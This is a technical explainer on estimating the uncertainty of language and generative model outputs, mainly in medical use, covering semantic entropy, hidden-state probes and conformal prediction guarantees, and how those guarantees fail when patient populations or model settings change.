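On a multiple-choice exam question, the probability of the letter a model picks is a clue to whether its answer is right. Doctors often need the pre-test probability instead, which is the chance that a patient has a certain disease, estimated before any test for it. The probability a model gives to "yes" when asked "Does the patient have sepsis?" may not be a good estimate of that chance.

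Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested uncertainty estimates on the records of 660 patients at a large US medical centre. They turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory values into text and asked two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, whether the patient had sepsis, arrhythmia or congestive heart failure, with A for yes and B for no. Physicians determined the true diagnoses by reading the charts. The mean AUC was 0.499 for scores based on token probabilities and 0.509 for the models' stated percentages, so neither method could distinguish patients with a condition from those without it.

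The token method gave every patient a probability between 0.323 and 0.337. This narrow range may partly be an artefact of how the researchers computed the score, but it explains the calibration results. Sepsis was present in 43% of the patients, arrhythmia in 16% and heart failure in 11%, so a constant 33% is off by 10, 17 and 22 points respectively. The ECE that Gao and colleagues report rises in the same order, from 0.07 for sepsis to 0.18–0.21 for arrhythmia and 0.21–0.25 for heart failure. The models look passably calibrated on sepsis only because it was common in this hospital's sample. A conventional classifier trained on the raw numbers outperformed both methods on all three diseases.

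Language models are not always worse than people at estimating probabilities. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) used five short written cases and found that a language model's stated pre-test probabilities had less error than those of 553 clinicians. But the clinicians' own estimates were poor. In the pneumonia case, their median estimate was 80% and the model's was 72%, while the reference range was 25–42%.

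### Semantic entropy

Repeated sampling needs no token probabilities. The developer asks the same question several times with some randomness switched on and checks whether the answers agree. This is difficult because two answers can have the same meaning but different wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) addresses this problem, and most later medical tests build on it.

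1. Sample. Put the question to the model ten times, varying only the random draw of tokens. Generate one more answer with the randomness turned almost off, and treat that as the model's answer.
2. Group by meaning. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes that judgement. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" end up together.
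3. Compute the entropy. Give each group *c* a probability *p*(*c*), either by adding up the token probabilities of its answers or by counting its share of the answers (the "discrete" version), and calculate

$$SE=-\sum_{c}p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Suppose an analyst asks a model ten times why a brigade has left its barracks. Six answers amount to "an exercise", three to "a relocation" and one to "preparation for an attack". The discrete semantic entropy is

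$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90\text{ nats}$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats, and ten answers of "an exercise" would give zero.

They would also give zero if the brigade were about to attack. Farquhar and colleagues state this limit. Their method detects what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with the random draw. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. The answers will agree and still be wrong if the model learned a common misconception, or if all ten rest on the same planted report.

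The entropy also doesn't show which answers disagreed. The commander who should raise the alert at any probability of attack above 10% would want to know that one answer in ten mentioned an attack, and she can't learn that from a value of 0.90 nats. The share of answers that mention an attack is itself a rough estimate. If the model has a 10% chance of answering "attack", a run of ten answers will contain no mention of it about 35% of the time. That 10% is also a frequency in the model's output, which may not match the probability that the brigade attacks.

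Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on exact wording. P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and uses the probability it assigns to the main one being true, reached 0.698. The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well as the full one, so it is useful for commercial models that give out only text. The models tested (Llama 2, Falcon and an early Mistral) are now several generations old, but the procedure doesn't depend on them.

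The step that groups answers by meaning can make errors. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one sample gave "1998" and others gave "1 October 1998". The procedure treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Whether a year and a full date count as the same answer depends on the use, as it would for a drug dose given with and without its interval.

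Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the sampled answers have the same meaning, so it can't show which of these consistent answers are more uncertain. *Multi-Modal Explainable Medical AI Assistant for Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes the measure as biased towards underestimating uncertainty in this case, and proposes using the token probabilities of the sampled sentences instead. This can separate consistent answers with low probability from those with high probability, but it won't help if the model gives a wrong answer high probability every time.

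### Medical tests of repeated answers

In multiple-choice tests, answers are easy to group, because those that pick the same option belong together. Testoni and Calixto sampled ten answers per question, shuffling the options each time so that the model couldn't favour a position, and found semantic entropy the best score overall across ten models. Good discrimination did not guarantee good calibration. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the highest AUC but was among the worst calibrated. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate model, at about 89%, but Llama-3.1-70B, with an accuracy of about 85%, was better calibrated.

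Calibration figures for semantic entropy depend on how a study converts entropy, which is not a probability, into a confidence score. *Calibrated?* (2026), which reports that mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion distorts both accuracy and confidence, divides the entropy by its maximum and subtracts the result from one. If ten answers split 6, 3 and 1 among four options, the confidence is 1 − 0.90/1.39, or about 0.35. Another study could reasonably use the share of answers that agree, 0.60, and get a different expected calibration error (ECE).

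Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, used the score to filter free-text answers. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 706 pairs of a medical image and a question, sampled 15 answers to each, and withheld the answer when the entropy exceeded 0.3. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 47% it still answered. The filter removed about 262 of its 341 wrong answers and about 110 of its 365 right ones. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose only from 54.8% to 63.8%, with 71% of the questions answered.

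Filtering didn't make either model dependable on the 125 questions about abnormalities. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 13.6% to 36.4%, but only 11 of its answers passed the filter, and 4 of those were right. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 12.8% to 9.7%, with 31 answers passing and only 3 of them right. The other 28 were wrong answers that the model gave consistently. Wienholt and colleagues conclude that the method enables reliable hallucination detection, which this result doesn't support. In their discussion, they more carefully call the work a proof of concept.

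Their entropy threshold of 0.3 uses base-10 logarithms, so the brigade example would score 0.39 instead of 0.90, and a program that applied the same threshold in nats would reject far more answers. With 15 samples, a 9 to 6 split between two diagnoses scores 0.292 and passes, while 12 matching answers plus three other diagnoses given once each score 0.313 and fail. Most doctors would trust the second pattern more, so it would be sensible to check the size of the largest group as well as the entropy.

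The filter cost about $0.72 per question with GPT-4o. Sampling cost $0.11, and the 210 comparisons between pairs of answers cost $0.61. Each question took about six seconds with all the calls running in parallel.

### The ultrasound comparison

Stated confidence and agreement can also be combined into one score. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, using 94 multiple-choice cases from the website of the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Four commercial models answered each case 20 times and rated their confidence each time. The study compared three scores: the stated confidence of the first answer, an agreement score (one minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum), and a hybrid. The hybrid multiplies each option's share of the answers by its average stated confidence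 and takes the highest product. If 12 of 20 answers choose A at an average of 80% and 8 choose B at 90%, A gets 48 and B gets 36, so the hybrid score is 48.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC: stated | AUC: agreement | AUC: hybrid | ECE: stated | ECE: agreement | ECE: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72% | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
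| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 55% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Han and colleagues favour the hybrid, the only score whose AUC was significantly above chance for all four models, but the evidence for it is weak. With 94 cases, the 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from 0.67 to 0.87 for the hybrid and from 0.65 to 0.86 for agreement alone, so the two are indistinguishable. For Claude, the first stated confidence did best, though that may also be luck, since averaging the ratings over 20 answers lowered the AUC. The researchers also acknowledge that they devised the hybrid after seeing these data. Its ECE is lower partly because the product of two numbers below one is smaller than either of them, which pulls down the scores of overconfident models.

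Agreement among repeated answers clearly outperformed stated confidence only for Gemini. Gemini's answers were also the most repeatable, and taking a majority vote over 20 of them reduced the number of correct cases from 70 to 68 because its errors tended to recur.

Generating repeated answers took a lot of time and tokens with models that reason at length before answering. One answer from GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average, ten took 16 minutes and twenty took 29 minutes. Parallel calls would shorten the wait but would not reduce token use, which was about 128,000 tokens per case for twenty answers. Han and colleagues judge that ten repetitions are about enough.

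### Probes on the model's internal activations

A probe tries to get the same information from a single run. As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations or hidden state. In Mistral-7B the final layer gives 4,096 numbers. Training a probe takes a set of questions with known answers. The developer runs the model on each question, saves the hidden state *h*, marks the model's answer right or wrong, and fits a simple classifier:

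$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

*w* is a list of 4,096 weights and *b* a constant, both learned from the marked examples. Once trained, the probe needs only one vector multiplication per answer, but it requires access to the hidden states, which makers of commercial models seldom give.

Answers marked as right or wrong are scarce in medicine, but a probe can be trained without them. The developer computes semantic entropy once for a set of questions, by repeated sampling, and trains the probe to predict that score from the model's hidden state. *Reverse Probing* (2026) includes these semantic entropy probes among the eight general methods that it adapts to clinical summaries. Like semantic entropy itself, the probes can miss errors that the model repeats every time, because those errors have low entropy and the probes learn to give them low scores.

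The main weakness of these probes is that they transfer poorly to new subjects. Farquhar and colleagues trained a probe of the first kind on 400 questions from one set and tested it on others. The sets covered trivia, reading comprehension, life sciences, search-engine questions and school mathematics. The probe did worse when the training and test sets differed, and semantic entropy, which needs no training, beat it even when they matched. With thousands of weights and only 400 examples, the classifier can fit features of one question set that are unrelated to whether an answer is wrong. This was one linear probe on older models, and larger, more varied training sets might give better results. Still, a hospital that trains a probe on cardiology questions has no grounds to trust it in oncology until it has tested it there.

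Gao and colleagues trained a classifier on hidden states to predict the disease instead of the model's errors. It was the best of their language-model methods and nearly matched the conventional classifier on sepsis. But it was fragile, since adding the patient's ethnicity to the text given to Mistral lowered the AUC for sepsis from 0.71 to 0.64. All 660 patients came from the same hospital, so the study does not show how well the classifier would work at another.

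### Images that a model generates or reconstructs

Generative models in radiology also produce images. They remove noise from a scan, correct for a patient's movement, or convert one type of scan into another to shorten time in the scanner. Many of these models are deterministic, so they always give the same output for the same input, and repeating a run gives no information about uncertainty. Developers have to introduce variation themselves. They can use an ensemble, which is several copies of a network trained from different random starting points, or dropout, which needs less computation and switches off random parts of a single network on each run.

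Lakara and Valdenegro-Toro (2022), in *Disentangled Uncertainty and Out of Distribution Detection in Medical Generative Models*, used both, along with two related techniques, on a model that converts one kind of brain MRI scan (T1-weighted) into another (T2-weighted). Each network *i* predicts a brightness μᵢ for every pixel and its own estimate σᵢ² of the noise there. The total variance of the pixel splits in two:

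$$\sigma^2=\underbrace{\text{mean}(\sigma_i^2)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\text{variance}(\mu_i)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If three networks predict a brightness of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, each with a noise variance of 0.01, the aleatoric part of the variance is 0.01 and the epistemic part is 0.06. Most of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks, which more training data could reduce. This split is available for image models but not for language models.

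The researchers then gave the MRI model head CT scans and photographs of faces, which it should never receive. Epistemic uncertainty rose in most cases, sometimes drastically, while aleatoric uncertainty distinguished these images from real MRI scans with only one of the techniques. Epistemic uncertainty could therefore help detect wrong inputs. But faces are easy to tell from brain scans, and MRI scans from a different manufacturer's machine would be a harder and more realistic test.

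Radiologists most fear invented anatomy, such as a lesion that isn't there or healthy tissue drawn in place of a tumour. Lakara and Valdenegro-Toro did not test for this error, and a map of pixel variance is poorly suited to finding it. If every network in an ensemble was trained on healthy brains, they may all replace a tumour with normal tissue, and the variance at that spot will be low. If half the networks draw a small dark lesion and half don't, the average image contains a faint grey smudge that no single network produced. The variance map then shows a moderately uncertain patch, but not that the networks disagree about whether there is a lesion. Comparing whole images and counting how many contain the lesion would be closer to what semantic entropy does for text.

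### Whether the model learned the right distribution

All these scores concern a particular output. A separate question is how sure anyone can be that the model learned the right distribution in the first place, for instance that a generator of synthetic chest X-rays produces rare diseases as often as they occur. Morales, Jurie and Fadili (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning*, point out that developers usually train one model, measure how far its output is from real data and report that one number. Training again from another random start gives another number. Morales and colleagues define the uncertainty as the variance of the measured distance *D* over random starts θ:

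$$U=\mathbb{E}_\theta[D^2]-\mathbb{E}_\theta[D]^2$$

In the experiment, *D* is a curve showing the trade-off between precision (how much of the output looks real) and recall (how much of the real variety the model can produce). The experiment used 30 small diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, at each of four network sizes, trained on points on a plane arranged in eight clusters. The two middle sizes gave the most consistent curves, and the smallest and largest varied more. Training on fewer examples made the curves vary more and worsened the results.

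This is a position paper with a toy example, and training 30 copies of a commercial language model is not feasible. The measure also captures only one kind of uncertainty. Thirty models trained on data from one university hospital could agree closely and all be wrong about the patients of a rural clinic.

### Long documents with many claims

A discharge summary or an intelligence assessment may contain fifty claims, and the reader needs to know which of them to check. One score for the whole text doesn't show which, and an average of token probabilities is worse, for the reasons already given. Generating the whole document ten times and comparing the versions doesn't work either, because no two versions would match in full, and a sentence about the patient's medication in one may appear where another has the family history.

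Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the text into single claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions to which the claim would be the answer. The original model then answers each question three times without seeing the claim. The claim's score is the semantic entropy of those answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions. They tested this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 minor public figures. The method found false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true. It also beat a version of P(True), except once the system had discarded more than a fifth of the claims. The computation required grows with the length of the text. Checking fifty claims, with two questions per claim and three new answers per question, takes 300 answers, plus the comparisons of their meanings.

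That extra computation makes sense for a document that someone will act on and that relies on what the model learned in training. If the developer has the hidden states and enough labeled examples, a trained detector that scores each token, as in *Reverse Probing*, can highlight doubtful words in a summary with much less computation. It can also score text written by another model or a person. For a document that must answer fixed questions, such as whether the scan showed a fracture, it takes less computation to ask the model each question separately as multiple choice and use the probability of the answer's letter.

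Summaries also need to be checked for whether they preserve the uncertainty in their source. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested this with 1,200 clinical documents in which annotators had marked 9,184 statements on a five-level scale of certainty. Three language models that summarised or revised the documents kept the original level less than half the time. They turned roughly two in five of the statements they retained into definite claims, so that "possible pneumonia" in the notes became "pneumonia" in the summary. A prompt that warned against this helped only slightly. Semantic entropy may not detect the error, because if every sampled version drops the word "possible", the versions agree with one another. The omission then shows up only in a comparison with the original notes.

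## Conformal prediction and its guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction turns an uncertainty score, such as token probability or semantic entropy, into a rule with a known error rate. The system returns a set of answers instead of a single one, and the set contains the right answer at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%. The score alone can rank answers from safest to most doubtful, but a doctor can't tell from it how often the answers she accepts will be wrong. The method works with any model and any score, though a poor score leads to large sets. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005).

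### The threshold rule

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration set of past cases with known answers that played no part in training the model. For a multiple-choice question it works like this:

1. Score each of the *n* calibration cases by how badly the model did on the right answer. A usual score is one minus the probability the model gave to the right option.
2. Choose an error rate α and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
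3. For a new case, score every option as if it were the right one, and return each option whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.88, the system returns every option with a probability of at least 12%. If the model gives a breathless patient 55% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure, 13% for a clot in the lung and 2% for asthma, the doctor sees the first three. If it gives another patient 97% for pneumonia, the doctor sees only pneumonia. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) uses the same method on medical question sets, with a 90% target and 30% of each set held back for calibration.

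The probabilities don't have to be calibrated for the guarantee to hold. If an overconfident model often gave the right option only 0.1%, the threshold would rise to about 0.999 and the sets would include every option above 0.1%. The size of the sets depends on how well the score ranks the options. A score of random noise would still reach 90% coverage (the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer), but with four options the average set would contain 3.6 of them.

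### Why exchangeability is enough

For a new case with input *X* and right answer *Y*, the guarantee is

$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

where *C*(*X*) is the set the system returns. The proof needs only exchangeability, the assumption that the past and new cases could be shuffled without changing their joint distribution.

If the new patient and the 99 calibration cases are exchangeable, the score for her true diagnosis is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. The set contains her diagnosis exactly when her score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. This puts her score in one of the first 90 places, which has a chance of 90 in 100. The argument holds for any disease, model or distribution of scores. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and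 colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning for a related method and adds an upper bound. When no two scores are equal, the success rate is less than 1/(*n* + 1) above the target, so with 99 calibration cases it lies between 90% and 91%.

The rule needs a minimum number of calibration cases. With eight cases and α = 0.1, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the system has to return every option. A 90% target therefore requires at least nine calibration cases, and a 99% target requires at least 99.

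The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets that a hospital might have drawn. A real hospital draws one set and keeps its threshold, so its long-run coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points with 99 calibration cases and one point with 999. None of these figures is guaranteed if the new patients come from a different population, because they are then no longer interchangeable with the calibration patients.

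### Sampling until the set is likely to hold a good answer

A system that writes radiology reports has no list of options to score, since the number of possible texts is practically unlimited. In *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023), the model writes the options itself. The system samples one report at a time and adds it to a set unless its probability is too low or it nearly repeats a report already there. Sampling stops when a confidence score for the whole set passes a threshold, or after 20 samples.

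If every sample independently had a 30% chance of being acceptable, seven samples would be enough for a 90% target, because the chance that all seven fail is 0.7⁷, or about 8%. In practice the chance is unknown and varies between cases. The researchers try many combinations of the three thresholds (for quality, similarity and stopping) on the calibration cases. For each combination, they count the cases in which no report in the set was acceptable and calculate how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were above the target. With 100 cases, a 10% target and a 5% risk of a wrong conclusion, a single combination passes only if at most four cases fail. Testing many combinations requires a further correction. If no combination passes, the system abstains.

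This method takes more work than the simple threshold rule but gives a stronger guarantee. With at least 95% probability over the draw of the calibration set, at least 90% of new prediction sets will contain an acceptable answer. A hospital with a single calibration set therefore knows that its risk of having drawn one that misses the 90% target is at most 5%.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on a small model they had tuned to write chest X-ray reports. They counted a report as acceptable if a program that labels 14 findings gave it the same labels as the radiologist's report. The average failure rate often matched the target and never exceeded it.

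Sampling also limits how low the error rate can go, because no threshold can put the right answer in the set if it never appears among the samples. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) calculates this limit. If 12 of 99 calibration questions have no right answer among their samples, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is 12/100, or 12%.

Wang and colleagues kept the conformal procedure but changed the score. At each layer of the network, they measured how much more predictable an answer became when the model was given the question. They added up these gains across the layers and averaged the total with the fraction of sampled responses that gave that answer. They tested this on the MedMCQA exam questions, sampling 20 answers to each. With a target error rate of 10%, the prediction sets from five open models missed the right answer in 8.5% to 9.1% of cases.

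At a 30% target error rate, the prediction sets from Qwen-2.5-7B contained an average of 1.63 of the four options, compared with 1.70 for the best rival method and 1.84 for a score based on entropy. These gains are modest, and few doctors would accept a tool that may leave out the right diagnosis three times in ten. A stricter target would make the sets larger.

### Removing claims from a single answer

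A clinician usually wants one text, not a set of them. Mohri and Hashimoto, in *Language models with conformal factuality guarantees* (2024), proposed keeping a single answer and deleting its doubtful parts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, describe the procedure:

1. Split each calibration answer into single claims, give each claim a confidence score and check whether it is true.
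2. For each answer, note the highest score that any false claim received. Deleting every claim at or below that score would leave only true ones.
3. Sort these values and take the one at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold.
4. In a new answer, delete every claim that doesn't score above the threshold, and join the rest into a text.

Suppose a summary makes four claims with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and only the third is false. The summary's value is 0.80, the score of its false claim. If the 90th smallest of 99 such values is 0.85, the system deletes every claim scoring 0.85 or less from new answers. By the same shuffling argument, at least 90% of the filtered answers will contain no false claim.

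The filter can meet this target by deleting nearly everything, because an empty answer contains no false claim. Rubashevskii and colleagues had two open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma-3 12B, write 300 texts in each of eight categories, such as biographies, cities and films. At a target of only 80%, the filter deleted about 82% of the correct claims from Mistral's texts and 81% from Gemma's, leaving an average of 3.7 and 4.6 claims per text. Chen and colleagues found that many answers were empty at strict targets. They recommend reporting the share of non-empty answers and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. In a discharge summary, deleting a true statement about a penicillin allergy could do as much harm as inventing a false one.

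Better scores preserve more of the text, but a bigger model does not necessarily give better scores. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to judge whether one passage supports another did at least as well as language models asked for their confidence, using less than a hundredth of the computation. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the filter to systems that search for documents in several rounds before answering. It describes the same trade-off, in which a strict target can leave a short or empty answer.

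The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels in the calibration set. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark claims as true or false and compared its labels with human ones on 40 claims. Agreement was good (an F1 score of 0.898), and most of the disagreements were correct claims that GPT-4o had marked false. These errors make the filter stricter than necessary. If GPT-4o instead marked false claims as true, they would remain in the filtered text and the measured error rate would not count them.

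### Selecting which reports to trust

Gui, Jin and Ren (*Conformal Alignment*, 2024) object that a set with at least one acceptable report leaves the user to work out which one it is, and that deleting claims can make an answer vague. They leave each report as the model wrote it, select some for doctors to use, and pass the others to human experts. Their method guarantees that, on average, at most a share α of the selected reports are bad.

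They start with X-rays for which a radiologist has already written a report. On some of these cases they train a simple classifier to predict whether the model's report will match the radiologist's, using signals such as semantic entropy and the similarity of 20 sampled reports. The other cases form the calibration set. Each new report then gets a *p*-value:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of bad calibration reports that score at least as high}}{n+1}$$

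If one bad report among 99 calibration cases scores at least as high as the new one, *p* is 2/100. To select from *m* new reports, the system finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest *p*-value is at most α*k*/*m*, and accepts the *k* reports with the smallest *p*-values. With ten reports and α = 0.1, the limits rise from 0.01 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01. If the four smallest *p*-values are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 and the others are all above 0.2, the system accepts four reports.

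Gui and colleagues compared this with the shortcut of accepting an answer whenever the model's own probability of being right is at least 1 − α. On trivia questions, the shortcut let through more errors than the target allowed and also accepted fewer good answers. At a 5% target, the conformal method accepted half of the good answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none from the weaker OPT-13B.

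On chest X-rays the method kept errors at the target, averaged over 500 runs, and about 500 reference cases were enough, though it accepted a smaller share of the good reports than it had of the good trivia answers. But a report counted as good if at least 12 of its 14 automatic labels matched the radiologist's, so one that missed a collapsed lung and invented a fracture would pass if the other 12 labels matched. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling program can disagree with human judgement and suggest using human labels instead. Until someone does so, the guarantee covers only matching labels, not whether a report is safe to act on.

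### Drug labels and radiology reports

A hospital may want a model to copy facts from medical records into a database. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, had GPT-4.1 extract items such as drug names and side effects from 1,000 US drug labels. They computed a confidence for each item from its token probabilities. Another model, GPT-5-mini, checked the items against the labels. For each label section, they chose the lowest confidence threshold at which no more than 5% of the accepted calibration items were wrong. Items below the threshold go to a person.

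| Section of the label | Items | Rejected | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse reactions | 63,442 | 0% | 98.7% |
| Indications and usage | 34,895 | 0% | 97.9% |
| Drug interactions | 7,251 | 59.8% | 94.8% |
| Contraindications | 2,109 | 41.5% | 96.6% |
| Paediatric use | 1,954 | 100% | none accepted |
| Pregnancy | 545 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Geriatric use | 468 | 0% | 100% |

Only 2.3% of all items were wrong, because the two largest sections make up most of the data and have few errors. A single threshold for the whole label would therefore have accepted every item, including those on children's use, about a quarter of which were wrong.

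The same method removed much more from 100 chest X-ray reports, which GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick processed with similar accuracy. At a 10% error target, it rejected 59.3% of GPT-4.1's items and 19.6% of Llama's, because Llama's confidence better separated correct items from incorrect ones. At 5%, it rejected everything from both. When each type of finding had its own threshold, it also rejected every finding that either model had labelled uncertain, because only 31% of GPT-4.1's and 44% of Llama's were correct. Doctors would have to read all the "possible" and "cannot exclude" findings themselves.

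Shrestha and Kim write that their method guarantees that at least 90% of accepted items are correct at the 10% target, but with a single threshold they report only 87.6% for GPT-4.1 and 87.0% for Llama. This is probably because their rule accepts any threshold that meets the target on the calibration items, without allowing for chance. A threshold that barely meets the target on one half of the data can easily miss it on the other half. Split conformal prediction allows for chance through the "+ 1" in its rank formula, and Quach and colleagues do so through their test of each threshold.

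### What an average can hide

Even with exchangeable cases and a correct rule, 90% coverage is an average over all patients. If a system covers 92% of the patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total and 72% of the rest, its overall coverage is

$$0.9\times 0.92+0.1\times 0.72=0.90$$

The guarantee holds, but patients in the smaller group are three and a half times as likely to get a set without their diagnosis. This tends to happen to groups whose cases are harder for the model, because a single threshold is too lax for them and too strict for everyone else. For example, when Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated one threshold for 16 categories of exam questions, using Llama-2-7B, coverage was above the target for professional medicine and below it for clinical knowledge.

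The cases a user acts on can also form such a group. Suppose a system returns a single diagnosis for 500 patients and all four options for another 500. The sets of four always contain the right answer, so all 100 misses that a 90% target allows can fall among the single diagnoses, and only 80% of those would then be right. A doctor who treats a single diagnosis as settled would be wrong one time in five, and so would a targeting cell that acted only when the system returned one label. Gui and colleagues warn that coverage does not carry over to the cases a user selects, so their method directly controls the error rate among selected reports. When Wang and colleagues grouped MedMCQA questions by set size, they measured a miss rate of about 31%, compared with 22% to 23% overall.

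### Guarantees for subgroups

The simplest remedy is to calibrate each group separately, as Shrestha and Kim did for sections of drug labels. According to *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026), Lu and colleagues did the same for images of skin conditions and showed that it could maintain coverage across demographic groups.

Calibrating each group separately requires knowing which group a new case belongs to and having enough past cases from every group. With only five calibration cases in a group, the system can meet a 90% guarantee only by returning every option. Splitting patients by age, sex, ethnicity and kidney function soon produces groups that small. If the splitting continues until each patient is a separate group, a new patient's group has no past cases.

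*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) calibrates a claim filter across several predefined groups together and adjusts the claim scores to keep more of the text. Rubashevskii and colleagues instead train a small network to predict from the question's wording how strict the threshold should be. They divide the scores by this prediction and calibrate one threshold on separate cases, so the overall guarantee holds even if the prediction is poor. The table compares the methods on texts by Gemma-3 12B, with a target of 80% of texts containing no false claims. The last column averages the figures for the eight categories.

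| Method | Needs the category | Lowest category | Highest category | Average gap from target | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | No | 65.1% (artworks) | 87.7% (films) | 6.5 points | 83% |
| One threshold per category | Yes | 79.3% | 81.0% | 0.5 points | 82% |
| Cherian and colleagues | Yes | 81.2% | 82.8% | 2.1 points | 89% |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues | No | 77.7% | 81.4% | 0.9 points | 82% |

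Separate thresholds deleted no more text overall but moved the deletions to the harder categories. The share of deleted claims rose from 81% to 88% in texts about artworks and fell from 85% to 80% in texts about films. The method of Cherian and colleagues kept every category above the target but deleted more in all of them. The learned adjustment gave results close to those of separate thresholds without knowing the category, but its results varied more between random splits of the data. The test texts were about subjects such as films and landmarks, with about 90 per category in each split, so these figures are weak evidence of how much of a clinical summary would be kept.

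Groups can also be defined by the correct answer instead of by the patient's characteristics. In the brigade example, ordinary coverage counts wrongly omitting "attack" the same as wrongly omitting "exercise". An intelligence agency could calibrate only on past cases that ended in an attack, so that the set includes "attack" before 90% of real attacks. This would take at least nine such cases, or at least 99 for a 99% rate. Few agencies have records of 99 attacks by one opponent that are similar enough to the next one to be exchangeable with it.

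## How a guarantee fails when the cases or the model settings change

A conformal threshold's 90% guarantee applies only to new cases that are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Exchangeability can fail when the mix of patients changes with the seasons, a model moves to another hospital, or an army fights in a new theatre against an opponent who has learned from earlier fighting. The system still labels its prediction sets 90% because no step in the calculation checks for exchangeability.

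A change in proportions is enough to break it. The system in the earlier example covered 92% of the patients in a large group and 72% of those in a small one, which averaged 90%. In a clinic where the small group makes up nine-tenths of the patients, coverage is

$$0.9\times 0.72+0.1\times 0.92=0.74$$

An opponent can push coverage even lower by choosing the cases the system faces. Suppose a vehicle-recognition system missed 10% of past cases, all of them lorries under one type of netting. If the opponent learns this and puts that netting on every vehicle, coverage falls from 90% to zero without any new tactic.

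Researchers have measured large drops in coverage in medicine, though with conventional risk models rather than generative ones. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), kidney-disease models with a target coverage of 0.90 reached as high as 0.97 on one set of patients but only 0.22 to 0.25 on records from a different source. One model gave a single label to every patient in the second set, so about three-quarters of its apparently certain answers were wrong. Results varied more in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026), which tested models that predict deaths from sepsis on four groups of patients outside their training data. One model kept an average coverage of 0.910, while others fell well short of 90% even though they distinguished patients who died from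 those who survived about as well. Recalibrating with known outcomes from the new patients brought coverage back to near the target for all the models.

### The same model and questions with different settings

Coverage can also fail when the cases stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only the model's quantization and temperature. Quantization stores the model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Temperature sharpens the token probabilities when it is below 1 and flattens them when it is above 1. Operators change both for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as fitting a model onto a smaller machine.

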